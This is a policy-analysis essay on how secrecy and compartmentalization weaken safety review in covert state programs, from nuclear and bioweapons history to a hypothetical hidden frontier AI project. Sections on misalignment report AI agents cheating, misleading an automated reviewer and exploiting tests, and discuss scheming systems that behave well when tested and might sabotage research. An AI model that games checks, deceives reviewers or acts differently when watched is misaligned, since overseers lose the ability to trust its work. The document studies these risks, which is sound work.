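# How secrecy weakens safety engineering in covert state programs, and what it implies for a hidden frontier AI project

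## What makes a program covert, and what safety engineering needs

Governments have developed nuclear weapons, biological weapons and military aircraft in secret. Secrecy keeps a program's methods from rivals, and some governments have also hidden a program's existence from the public, legislators or treaty inspectors. The same measures exclude most of the people who could find the program's faults.

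Artificial intelligence may raise this problem again. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would ban or license the largest AI projects, and a state that signed one but carried on anyway would have to hide the work. The question is whether having to hide an AI project would make it more likely to go wrong than an open project with the same capability and resources.

### Classified, compartmentalized, covert

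The government admits that a classified program exists but keeps its content secret. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out a uniform system for classifying, safeguarding and declassifying such information. The Pentagon adds stricter rules for its "special access programs", and the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.11* (2024), the instruction for managing them, sorts them by how much the department will admit. Outsiders may know that an acknowledged program exists, but its technologies, materials and techniques stay secret. The department will not confirm to any unauthorized person that an unacknowledged program exists. Some unacknowledged programs are also "waived", meaning that the Secretary of Defense has lifted the usual reporting duties. On the congressional defense and intelligence committees, normally only the chair, the senior member of the other party,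 the staff directors and one security manager have access to a waived program.

A covert program is one whose existence or true purpose the state hides, often because the program breaks an agreement. An unacknowledged Pentagon program is covert in this sense even if it breaks no agreement. American usage is narrower. DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, explains that "covert action" in US law means influencing conditions abroad while hiding the American role, whereas military doctrine uses "clandestine" for operations that are themselves concealed. A secret laboratory would be clandestine under these definitions. The broader sense of "covert" is more useful for thinking about safety, because reviewers cannot inspect a laboratory they do not know exists, whoever sponsors it.

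Compartmentalization divides the work within a program so that each person learns only what managers judge that person's task to require. The usual rule is "need to know", which the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) defines as a determination that someone requires specific classified information to carry out an authorized government function. The manual also requires separate rooms when several compartmented programs share a secure facility and some of the staff have not been briefed on the other programs. Managers can choose how strictly to divide the work, however. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) limits access to the minimum number of people necessary, but it also lets people with a need to know see similar information elsewhere in the program structure to support collaboration and innovation.

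These properties can come apart, as five cases show:

- The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, was covert toward the public and most of Congress. Patterson (1945), then Under Secretary of War, wrote that its money came from funds for the Army's engineers and for "Expediting Production", and that officials had mentioned the project to a House subcommittee "in a general way" in secret sessions.
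- The Savannah River reactors in South Carolina made material for American nuclear weapons after the war. The public knew that they were there, and much of what went on inside was secret, under a regime of information control that, as Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, describes, passed from the Army to a civilian commission in 1946. They were classified and not covert.
- The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and went on developing them. That program was covert in the fullest sense, since the state hid its purpose and the purpose broke a treaty.
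- An AI company may let only a few teams know about its newest model. This is compartmentalization inside an organization that everybody knows to be building AI, with no state secret involved.
- A state may run an AI project that it hides from treaty inspectors. No such treaty is in force, so the case is hypothetical. It would be covert, and probably compartmentalized too.

The concealment in these cases was not, or would not be, total. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview about the secret funding of the bomb, puts the number of lawmakers who knew at seven or eight. But Patterson's subcommittee had heard something, and he added that members of Congress had learned a good deal from their constituents. Aftergood (2014) reports that the project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations. Curiosity did not always lead to scrutiny. Senator Harry Truman had questions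 about the project's unexplained expenses until the Secretary of War persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Safety depends on people who can examine a project, and there may be hardly any of them even when many others know that something is going on.

Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, shows that a covert program does not have to isolate its scientists from one another. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted strict need-to-know. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, insisted on weekly scientific colloquia, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes how a white badge admitted senior staff to his lectures on the project's progress and problems. In a memo reproduced in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted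 Data*, Oppenheimer looked for a middle ground between Groves's system and the free exchange that most of the scientists preferred. A covert program can therefore avoid some of the harm that compartmentalization does, and a publicly known program can suffer it too.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will first exist inside the companies that build them, and that some may never leave. They concede that little public information exists about how companies use such systems internally. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted the kind of treaty a state might try to evade, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴.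 *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵. A covert project at the frontier would therefore have to hide thousands of specialized chips and the power supply to run them.

### Four things that safety engineering needs

Safety engineering means finding hazards, reducing them, checking the result and learning from failures. Much of it is technical, but it also depends on how people are organized, and concealment interferes with that.

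Safety engineering needs people who can recognize a hazard. An odd instrument reading is a warning only to someone who knows what the reading should be. A secret program draws these people from those who have the needed skill and whom the state trusts enough to clear. A covert program also cannot advertise for them. The Department of Defense's policy admits a person who has a need to know, holds the necessary clearance, meets the personnel security requirements and will contribute to running or overseeing the program. Safety specialists can meet these criteria, but the instruction to keep numbers to the minimum works against them, because a tenth expert who would have caught what the other nine missed looks unnecessary until the flaw is discovered. A state hiding an AI project would have a stronger reason to keep numbers down. Wasil and colleagues list whistleblowers as one way to detect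 a violation, and say an evader would likely respond with secrecy measures and a smaller organization.

Safety engineering also needs independent review by competent people who are free to object and do not answer to those responsible for the work or its schedule. Hiding a program's existence threatens this review most directly, because regulators, academic critics and rival laboratories cannot comment on something they have never heard of, and everyone who has heard of it was let in by the program. Secret programs can still arrange some review. The Pentagon's director of operational testing selects special access acquisition programs for test oversight, and a Department of Defense instruction allows staff of the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, into specific projects. But department officials decide whether to grant that access, and they may be slow to do so when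 the news is likely to be bad.

Some evidence suggests that secrecy affects how well programs are run. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) recalled that the intensive secrecy of special access programs "seemed to foster mismanagement", citing multi-billion-dollar failures such as the abandoned A-12 naval aircraft. In 1991 the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the special access system was harming the national security it was supposed to support. This is weak evidence about safety, because the complaints concern money and management, and openly acknowledged weapons programs have also wasted billions. The Federation added that such concerns had become less frequent as administration grew more standardized, but that it was impossible to say whether the programs had become more successful.

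Safety engineering needs information to reach people who can act on it, and compartmentalization threatens this. On the Manhattan Project, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Under such rules, a warning from one site to another has to go up to someone cleared for both, who must recognize it as a warning and pass it down. In an AI project, this could fail in many places. Three teams may each have information that looks harmless on its own: one has noticed that a model behaves differently when it has internet access, another knows that a recent change in training could explain the difference, and the third is about to connect the model to new systems.

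Last, somebody must have time to stop and fix what has gone wrong. Any project may be rushed by a rival, a budget deadline or an impatient minister, but a covert one has a further reason to hurry, because it could be discovered. Wasil and colleagues describe how outsiders might find a hidden AI project through satellite images, patterns of power use, customs records, financial transactions or informants, and each extra month of work gives them more time to do so. Repairs can also attract attention if they involve ordering unusual equipment or bringing in new people.

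Not every program faces all of these pressures. The AI company in the earlier list restricts information between its teams, but it can hire in public and has no treaty inspectors to fear. Savannah River's existence was not secret. A hidden state AI project, by contrast, could face all of these pressures at once.

### Misalignment, and why tests can miss it

Frontier AI means systems at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Developers train such a system rather than writing out its behavior line by line. An automated process adjusts the system's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the output scores better on some measure. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions, and point out that nobody can say with certainty why a system made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

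An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or follows constraints, other than those its developers intended. A system has a goal, in this sense, if it steers toward some outcome across many different situations, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. Alignment research aims to make systems pursue the intended goals and to check whether they do.

The checking is harder than it sounds. Suppose that developers train a system to write software and reward it whenever the software passes a set of automatic checks. Training might produce a system that aims to write correct software, or one that aims only to pass the checks. The two behave identically unless a check has a gap that the second system can exploit. Scher and colleagues cite several reports of current models exploiting unintended solutions despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it.

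Passing a test may be only weak evidence that an AI system is aligned. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an aligned system passes a certain test 99% of the time and a misaligned one passes it 95% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is aligned by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If the misaligned system passed only 30% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds by 3.3. Running more weak tests adds evidence slowly, and adds hardly any if they all miss the same failures. Better tests come from people who can imagine a failure before they have seen it, so the supply of experts and critics directly affects how much a passed test can show.

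A capable system could also pass a test because passing is useful to it. Stix and colleagues use "scheming" for AI systems that covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals. If such a system could tell a test from real use, it might behave well in the test and differently afterwards, and the ratio in the example above would shrink toward 1 however many tests the developers ran. Stix and colleagues are particularly concerned that a company could unknowingly use a scheming system for its own AI research, where the system could gain access and resources without anyone noticing. Nuclear and biological hazards have no counterpart to this, because they don't change their behavior in response to being tested.

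### The right comparison

The useful comparison is between a covert AI project and a known one that is otherwise equal, because many of a hidden project's faults would exist without the secrecy. Scher and colleagues believe that AI developers in general are not on track to solve alignment before they build systems far more capable than people. Other researchers dispute that judgment, but it applies to famous companies as much as to secret laboratories. If we compared a covert project with an ideal one, we would blame secrecy for the immaturity of the whole field.

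A project is "known" if outsiders know that it exists and what it is for, even if it classifies its methods, vets its staff and guards its weights closely. "Otherwise equal" means that both projects start with the same budget, chips, technical goal and national supply of talent, and face the same rivals. Any differences that then arise because one project must hide, such as a smaller staff or a missing reviewer, count as effects of concealment, so the comparison should not hold them equal.

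The size of the effect also depends on how dangerous the known project is. If alignment is so hard that nearly any frontier project would produce a misaligned system, concealment can add little risk. If alignment is easy, concealment would also add little, because even a poorly reviewed project would probably get it right. Concealment would matter most in between, where success is possible but depends on careful work.

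No two historical programs differ only in whether they were secret. The Soviet biological program was hidden, but it also operated under a different government, courts and press from Western laboratories, and a state willing to break a treaty may have been careless about safety to begin with. The Manhattan Project was secret, but it was also rushed because of the war. A covert program's accident record therefore reflects the state that ran it and the circumstances of the time as well as its secrecy. The record shows the effects of secrecy only where one can trace a particular failure to something that concealment prevented.

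If a treaty bans the project, an equivalent project that was publicly known would also be illegal, so the hidden project should be compared with the same project in a world where the state could admit to it. This comparison isolates the effect of secrecy on the project. It doesn't show whether a ban is worthwhile, because a ban that drives one project into hiding may also stop several others from starting.

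## Too few cleared experts

A hidden AI project can use less of its country's talent than a known one could. Any secret project has to vet its staff, but a hidden one must also recruit people without first telling them what the job is, and anyone it approaches may talk.

### How the cleared pool shrinks

Nationality rules probably exclude the most people, at least in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and took the country of each person's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. Of those working at American institutions, 31% had earned that degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India. The sample is old, but of the 100 Chinese researchers in it who worked in the United States in 2019,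 87 still worked there in 2025.

The 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were all immigrants, and seven came from China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). The foreign share is lower among ordinary staff. BestHub's *Why the US AI Talent Edge Is Crumbling*, a second-hand summary of a Boston Consulting Group report, puts the foreign share at 36–38% for AI jobs at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and at 67% for elite researchers.

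Some of these people have become American citizens and could apply for a clearance, but citizenship may not be enough. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists to work out how the US government might securely build AI far more capable than people. They want the vetting to cover travel history and where relatives live, because the Chinese government can put pressure on researchers through family in China. They concede that this forces a trade-off between security and the depth of technical talent. Most of their interviewees are anonymous, but Harris and Harris favor tighter security, so they have little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks.

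China would lose fewer people this way. NSPC (2026), a national security policy center, cites a study of 4,622 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, which found that 38% of top researchers were Chinese in 2025, up from 29% in 2020. A hidden Chinese project could recruit from a large group of citizens, although some of the best work in the United States. A small country would have few experts of any nationality.

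National security professionals told Harris and Harris that vetting for a Top Secret clearance is too slow and still misses things, such as a criminal record in a county where the applicant used to live. If a training run begins while a safety specialist is still waiting for a clearance, it goes ahead without that person's review of the design. The rules allow some exceptions, though, and Harris and Harris suggest expanding Limited Access Authorization, a program that helps American national laboratories hire foreign scientists.

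A known project with classified methods would face all of these obstacles too. Hiding the project adds others, the first being that some researchers may refuse to join on grounds of conscience. If a treaty banned the work, the researchers most worried about misalignment would object most to breaking it, though some might join anyway in the hope of making the project safer. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best researchers would accept remote sites and close surveillance because they see the work as a calling, but the project they were writing about broke no treaty. If most of the worried researchers refuse, those inside the project will be less worried on average than those outside, and they may look less hard for faults.

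Each recruit is also a possible leak. According to Harris and Harris, an expert can pass on some of the most valuable AI methods in a ten-minute conversation. Revealing that a project exists would take less time. Security officers may be especially wary of people who complain. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that AI labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. A hidden project would have more reason to keep such people out, and some of them would be the most willing to report a hazard.

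Few people do alignment research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that there are about 600 full-time-equivalent researchers in technical AI safety and another 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. The author guessed the number for each organization after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One commenter noticed that the author had always revised the count upward and suggested that it might be 50–100% too low, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. But the count includes work on subjects such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), and not all of that is alignment research in a narrow sense.

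Suppose that 1,000 people have the right skills, half of them work in the sponsoring country, 40% of those hold the right citizenship, and 80% of those pass the vetting. That leaves 160 people. A known project that persuades half of them to join gets 80. A hidden project that risks approaching only half of them, and persuades half of those, gets 40. These shares are assumed and the real ones could be quite different, but because they multiply, several moderate restrictions can combine into a severe one.

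### Know-how that is hard to pass on

Cleared experts must also learn from one another, and covert programs tend to be bad at this. The evidence comes from biological weapons programs. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that a program can gather all the necessary information and expertise and still fail, because success also depends on how it organizes the work and manages its staff. Ouagrham-Gormley expanded the argument in a 2014 book of the same name, for which she interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan.

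Her argument starts from the limits of written instructions. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into a protocol, a formula or a blueprint. Tacit knowledge is know-how that they cannot fully write down, such as how a culture looks when it is about to fail. Newcomers learn it by working for a long time beside someone who has it, and people lose it if they stop practicing. Large projects also depend on communal knowledge, which is divided among a team's members so that nobody has all of it. Tacit and communal knowledge spread best when colleagues work close together, move between departments, talk informally and trust one another.

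A covert program has reasons to discourage every one of these habits. Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that running a program covertly restricts the spread of knowledge more than ordinary program management does. Soviet authorities, for example, chose not to link the parts of their biological program directly, so that no one would know too much about it. She blames this decision for many of the program's troubles in scaling up from laboratory samples, a step that requires researchers and production engineers to keep consulting each other.

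Her book compares what several programs spent with what they achieved:

| Program | Duration | Estimated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Bombs with several traditional agents; work on engineered pathogens stayed exploratory |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years alone | Bombs that would have destroyed most of the liquid agent inside them |
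| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal with half a dozen agents |

Secrecy cannot fully explain these results. The American program also did poorly, although it was not hiding a violation of the treaty banning such weapons, because President Nixon ended the program in 1969, before the treaty existed. In a discussion of the book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, attribute the American failure to divided management, poor coordination and low priority. An open program could also have two problems found in the Soviet and Iraqi programs: harsh punishment for failure, which led staff to report fake results, and political leaders who appointed scientists for their loyalty.

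The Soviet case looks less like a failure when judged by its factories' output. Eden and colleagues cite a report that, even after signing the treaty, the Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax, along with smaller but still enormous amounts of smallpox and plague. Because knowledge circulated poorly, the ambitious research on new pathogens suffered more than the mass production of old ones did.

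Ouagrham-Gormley set out to explain why programs fail to produce weapons, so the claim that they also handle hazards badly is a further inference. It is plausible because recognizing a hazard often takes the same kind of experience as making a process work. But a program that cannot pass on its know-how may never build anything dangerous, in which case concealment makes the world safer. Concealment makes a finished system more dangerous only if it damages safety work more than capability work.

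There is some reason to expect this in AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that researchers who want to make a system more capable can usually measure their success. They train a model, score it on a benchmark (a standard test), adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers cannot safely release a powerful system to see whether it does serious harm, so they have to judge what indirect evidence implies, and that judgment is harder to write down than a benchmark score. A state could also steal a model's weights, which would give it a capable system without the people who learned its peculiarities during training.

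The comparison with biology is weaker in other respects. Software can be copied exactly, whereas living organisms change and die. And if experts can explain valuable methods to one another in ten minutes, some AI know-how must be fairly easy to pass on. Tacit knowledge probably matters less to an AI project than it did to the Soviet program, though it may still matter a good deal for judging safety.

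### What more reviewers can and cannot find

A simple model shows how the number of experts affects the faults that remain. Suppose that n people review a system with many serious flaws, and that each reviewer has a chance p of finding any particular flaw, whatever the others find. One reviewer misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose also that a share c of the flaws lies in a shared blind spot, so that nobody in the group would find them. The share of flaws that survives the review is then

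c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

All the inputs in the following table are illustrative, including the assumed 5% chance that each reviewer finds a flaw outside the blind spot (p = 0.05).

| Reviewers | Flaws that survive if c = 0.10 | Flaws that survive if c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 52% |
| 40 | 22% | 35% |
| 80 | 11% | 26% |
| 200 | 10% | 25% |

The earlier calculation gave a known project 80 experts and a hidden one 40. If all of them acted as reviewers and the blind spot were 10%, hiding the project would roughly double the share of surviving flaws, from 11% to 22%. Going from 80 reviewers to 200 would barely lower that share, because additional reviewers of the same kind reduce only the second term of the formula. The share can never fall below c, the blind spot.

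Vetting can affect c as well as n. A project that admits only citizens, relies on personal recommendations and turns away people who complain will end up with staff who went to the same universities and believe many of the same things. With 20 reviewers, raising c from 0.10 to 0.25 lets another 10% of the flaws through, and cutting the number of reviewers from 40 to 20 adds twice as many. The main problem for a very small project is therefore having too few people, while in a larger one their similarity matters more. People with different training could reduce c, which is one reason to want outsiders.

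Each extra reviewer also makes a hidden project more likely to leak. If each person had a 0.2% chance per year of revealing the project, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 4% with 20 people and 33% with 200. Managers who wanted to keep the project secret might stop at 20, even if they knew more reviewers would find more flaws.

The model probably overstates how much adding reviewers helps, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose that, outside the blind spot, each reviewer has a 9% chance of finding any given flaw in one half and a 1% chance in the other half. The average is still 5%, but with c at 0.10, 20 reviewers now leave 54% of all flaws and 200 leave 16%. The reviewers soon find the easy flaws, often several times over, but are slow to find the hard ones.

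In N-version programming, several teams write their own versions of a program without consulting one another, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, and the method is only as reliable as they expected if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the task. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The experimenters ran every program on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

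Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded in more than 99% of cases. But more than one program failed in 1,255 cases, while their individual failure rates imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of zero as well as one of 180 degrees. Using two universities did not help, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis occurred at both. Experience did not help either, since the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others.

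The experiment used a single small task, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and they were writing programs rather than reviewing them. Knight and Leveson themselves said the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of the method attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misstated what they did. The experiment does show that people who have never spoken to one another can share a misconception, and a reviewer with the same misconception about angles would probably approve the faulty program.

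A project would also struggle to find out how large its blind spot is. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that when software has to be extremely reliable, engineers cannot show by experiment that separately written versions fail independently, and that other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. An AI project would face the further difficulty that, by definition, none of its own people would notice the flaws it was trying to measure.

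### Whether AI can replace the missing people

Large language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, reports that people have started experimenting with this again. The same cheap labor might make up for a shortage of safety researchers, since AI agents need no clearance and anyone with enough chips can run thousands of them.

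The best evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They chose ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and set five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and applied it to a small, openly available model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and disqualified any method that made it significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could see one another's results and repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

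For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The researchers proposed something for seven of the failures, and for all seven the agents found a better method than the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

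The contest favored the agents, which could keep the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the researchers couldn't revise the ideas they submitted. That may not matter to a project with hardly any researchers, since it needs usable methods. Some details would suit a hidden project particularly well. In a test on sycophancy, cutting off the agents' internet access made no detectable difference, so they might work equally well in a sealed facility, although Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once. The agents also did no better when they started from a human idea.

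The agents could also improve a model slightly more capable than themselves. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

But people had already identified all ten failures and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work toward without a benchmark, and that a failure too minor to measure in today's models could become dangerous in a more capable one. A hidden project can download the public benchmarks and fix the failures they measure. If its system develops a new kind of fault, the agents will not have a test for it until someone devises one.

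Many copies of an agent also don't amount to many independent experts. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed trained the model on better answers it had generated itself. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one of two answers over the other. The agents did change approach on some other failures when an alternative scored better. But they had all read the same survey and ran on the same weights, so in the review model, adding copies would raise n much more than it would lower c.

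Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. No cheating attempt became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, and the agents ran on the same model. The 2.4% would therefore omit any trick the model failed to recognize as cheating.

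Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that the harder problem is judging the agents' research. Somebody has to decide whether good test scores mean that a system is safe in situations nobody has tested. People are unreliable at such judgments. Agents that learn from human approval will also learn to produce work that looks right to people, so the mistakes left in that work will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Suppose agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next system is safe. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption about how AI systems behave, a reader who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

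This is an argument rather than an experiment, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers share assumptions too. Their evidence that current models mislead people comes from artificial tests, such as coding tasks with no honest solution, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. Chen and colleagues do not dispute the wider point, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues' paper as a reason for choosing failures that benchmarks can measure.

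AI labor would therefore help a hidden project most with known, measurable failures, where it might remove much of the disadvantage. It would help less with judging whether the whole system is safe. Only cleared people can make that judgment, and agents that produce research faster give each of them more to check. They could use other AI systems to do the checking, for example by having two systems debate a claim in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help, but that none yet works well on large bodies of evidence that rest on shared assumptions.

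All of this assumes that the agents are trying to help. Bowkis and colleagues deliberately leave aside the possibility that the first generation of agents is already scheming and sabotages the research. If a hidden project used such agents because it had too few human experts, it would have only those few experts to discover the sabotage.

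## No outside review and no publication

A project with too few experts could ask outsiders to check its work, as many engineering projects do. Outsiders may know things the staff don't. They also lose nothing if the schedule slips, and they bring rules that others worked out, often after accidents the project has never had. All of this could shrink the blind spot in the earlier review model.

These benefits don't always come together. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, a team from the US Department of Energy looked at the N-Reactor, a weapons-material reactor at Hanford in Washington State, and decided that it needed no drastic changes. Energy Secretary John Herrington then asked six nuclear plant specialists to reappraise the reactor separately. They reported faulty equipment and widespread complacency about safety, and Herrington ordered a shutdown (Goodwin, 1988, *Perils of Aging US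 Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear*). The department's team was presumably competent enough to notice these problems, so the specialists' independence probably made the difference, though they may simply have been better engineers.

Outside experts can review a program without publishing their findings. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reports that reviewers from the National Academy of Sciences privately gave officials at five research reactors a long, detailed list of safety problems, then published a much milder report. Publication also allows uninvited reviewers to find mistakes and other organizations to learn from them. A classified program may be able to publish something about its hazards, but a covert program can't publish anything that would reveal its existence.

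### The P-reactor start-up

The Savannah River plant made plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of nuclear warheads. The chemical company Du Pont ran the plant's reactors for the Department of Energy, which oversaw their safety itself. In August 1988, Du Pont's operators restarted one of them, the P-reactor, and continued even though it was not behaving as they had predicted. *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River, S.C.* (Peach, 1988) is the fullest account. It is testimony to Congress by Peach of the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

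The reactor had been idle for four months. The department had shut it down in April to check whether it could withstand earthquakes, and expected the work to take two weeks. By the time it shut down, the reactor had made about 70% of the tritium planned for that run, and the tritium stayed inside. No Savannah River reactor had ever been off for so long with so much tritium in it.

To start the reactor, operators slowly pull out control rods, which absorb neutrons, until a chain reaction sustains itself. A Du Pont engineer had calculated how far out the rods needed to be. On the morning of August 7, the rods reached that position and the chain reaction did not start. The supervisor briefly discussed this with the engineer, who was in the control room. They contacted nobody outside, and the operators kept pulling out the rods. The chain reaction began 50 minutes later, with the rods much further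 out than predicted.

Something in the core was therefore absorbing far more neutrons than the engineer had allowed for. Reactivity, measured here in "dollars", indicates how near a reactor is to sustaining a steady power level. Raising the power safely takes a few cents. The P-reactor was short by about four dollars, one and a half times the largest previous discrepancy at Savannah River. If that much reactivity had suddenly returned, the power would have risen too fast for the operators to prevent serious damage to the reactor.

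That evening the control room supervisor mentioned the missed prediction in a routine Sunday call to the operations superintendent. The superintendent did not consider it a safety issue, because he knew of no way for so much reactivity to disappear and then return. His reasoning was weak, since he could not explain where the reactivity had gone either. By the next morning the reactor had reached 90% of its authorized power. Xenon, a neutron-absorbing product of the nuclear reaction, then built up faster than the operators could compensate. They shut the reactor down at about 5 a.m. on August 9, some 41 hours after the chain reaction began.

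A physicist in Du Pont's own laboratory soon found the mistakes. Tritium decays into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons, and the engineer had not accounted for this. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so only about 2% of it would have decayed in four months, but that was enough to explain about half of the discrepancy. The engineer had also miscalculated the effect of xenon and samarium left over from earlier operation, and had forgotten three control rods that were still in the core.

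Nobody had checked his calculation. Du Pont's procedures called for a second person to review such calculations when operators had loaded new material into the core, but Du Pont and the department reasoned that this core had not changed while the reactor was off. The department's readiness review focused on the earthquake repairs. A Du Pont physicist told GAO that the staff could have calculated the effect of the decaying tritium if anyone had thought of it.

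Commercial reactors operated under stricter rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required operators to compare a reactor's actual behavior with the prediction, assess any large difference at once and shut down if they could not account for it. The P-reactor's discrepancy was almost three times the amount that would have forced a commercial reactor to shut down. Savannah River's procedures gave no guidance on such discrepancies, and Du Pont told GAO that its slow, methodical start-ups did not require the comparison.

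The department could have caught what Du Pont had missed, but it approved a restart on the day of the shutdown. It relied on an analysis that nobody else had reviewed and whose method the physicist had not yet written up. The head of the department's local safety branch told GAO that his group had neither the expertise nor the resources to verify the analysis. For six days the local office believed the discrepancy was half its real size. Staff from the department's headquarters safety office who worked at the plant might have asked harder questions, but the local office had not invited them to the meeting, an omission that its manager called an oversight.

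Headquarters then sent a technical team of four, three of them from other laboratories. Working with the headquarters staff at the plant, the team recommended a shutdown. They withdrew the recommendation a day later because they thought the rest of the department had agreed on a milder response, and they told GAO that they had felt "backed in a corner". But the assistant secretary in charge of safety agreed with them and remembered asking his staff to draft the shutdown order. The department now had competent reviewers, but they did not feel free to insist. Du Pont finally shut the reactor down on August 17, after the local office sent it a stern letter. By then, interviews had shown that the operating staff would do the same thing again in the same situation.

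The department also had an advisory committee on nuclear safety, which it set up after the National Academy of Sciences recommended independent oversight. The committee's chairman heard about the start-up from a newspaper reporter, a week after the department knew of the problem. If the reactor had been covert, no reporter would have told him. The chairman suggested that Congress might have to give a proposed independent board more power because the department seemed reluctant to share information.

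GAO concluded in hindsight that the P-reactor had not been out of control and had endangered neither workers nor the public. An unexpected power rise after the August 10 restart led to alarming headlines, but by the department's figures it was less than 1% and the operator corrected it immediately. Peach complained that the operators had carried on without knowing whether it was safe. The case is therefore evidence of a weakness in how people made decisions, but it does not show that weak review caused an accident.

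### Secrecy or poor management?

At the September 30, 1988 hearing where Peach testified, two congressional committees released a 1985 memo in which a Du Pont supervisor had listed the 30 "incidents of greatest significance" at the plant's reactors since 1957. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Discloses Accident History at Nuclear Plant* reported that fuel rods had melted in one incident and that a chain reaction had nearly gone out of control in another. The Energy Department said it had not known about the accidents until its inspectors investigated the events of August, but it withdrew this claim within days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), an assistant secretary acknowledged that Du Pont had notified the department and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission.

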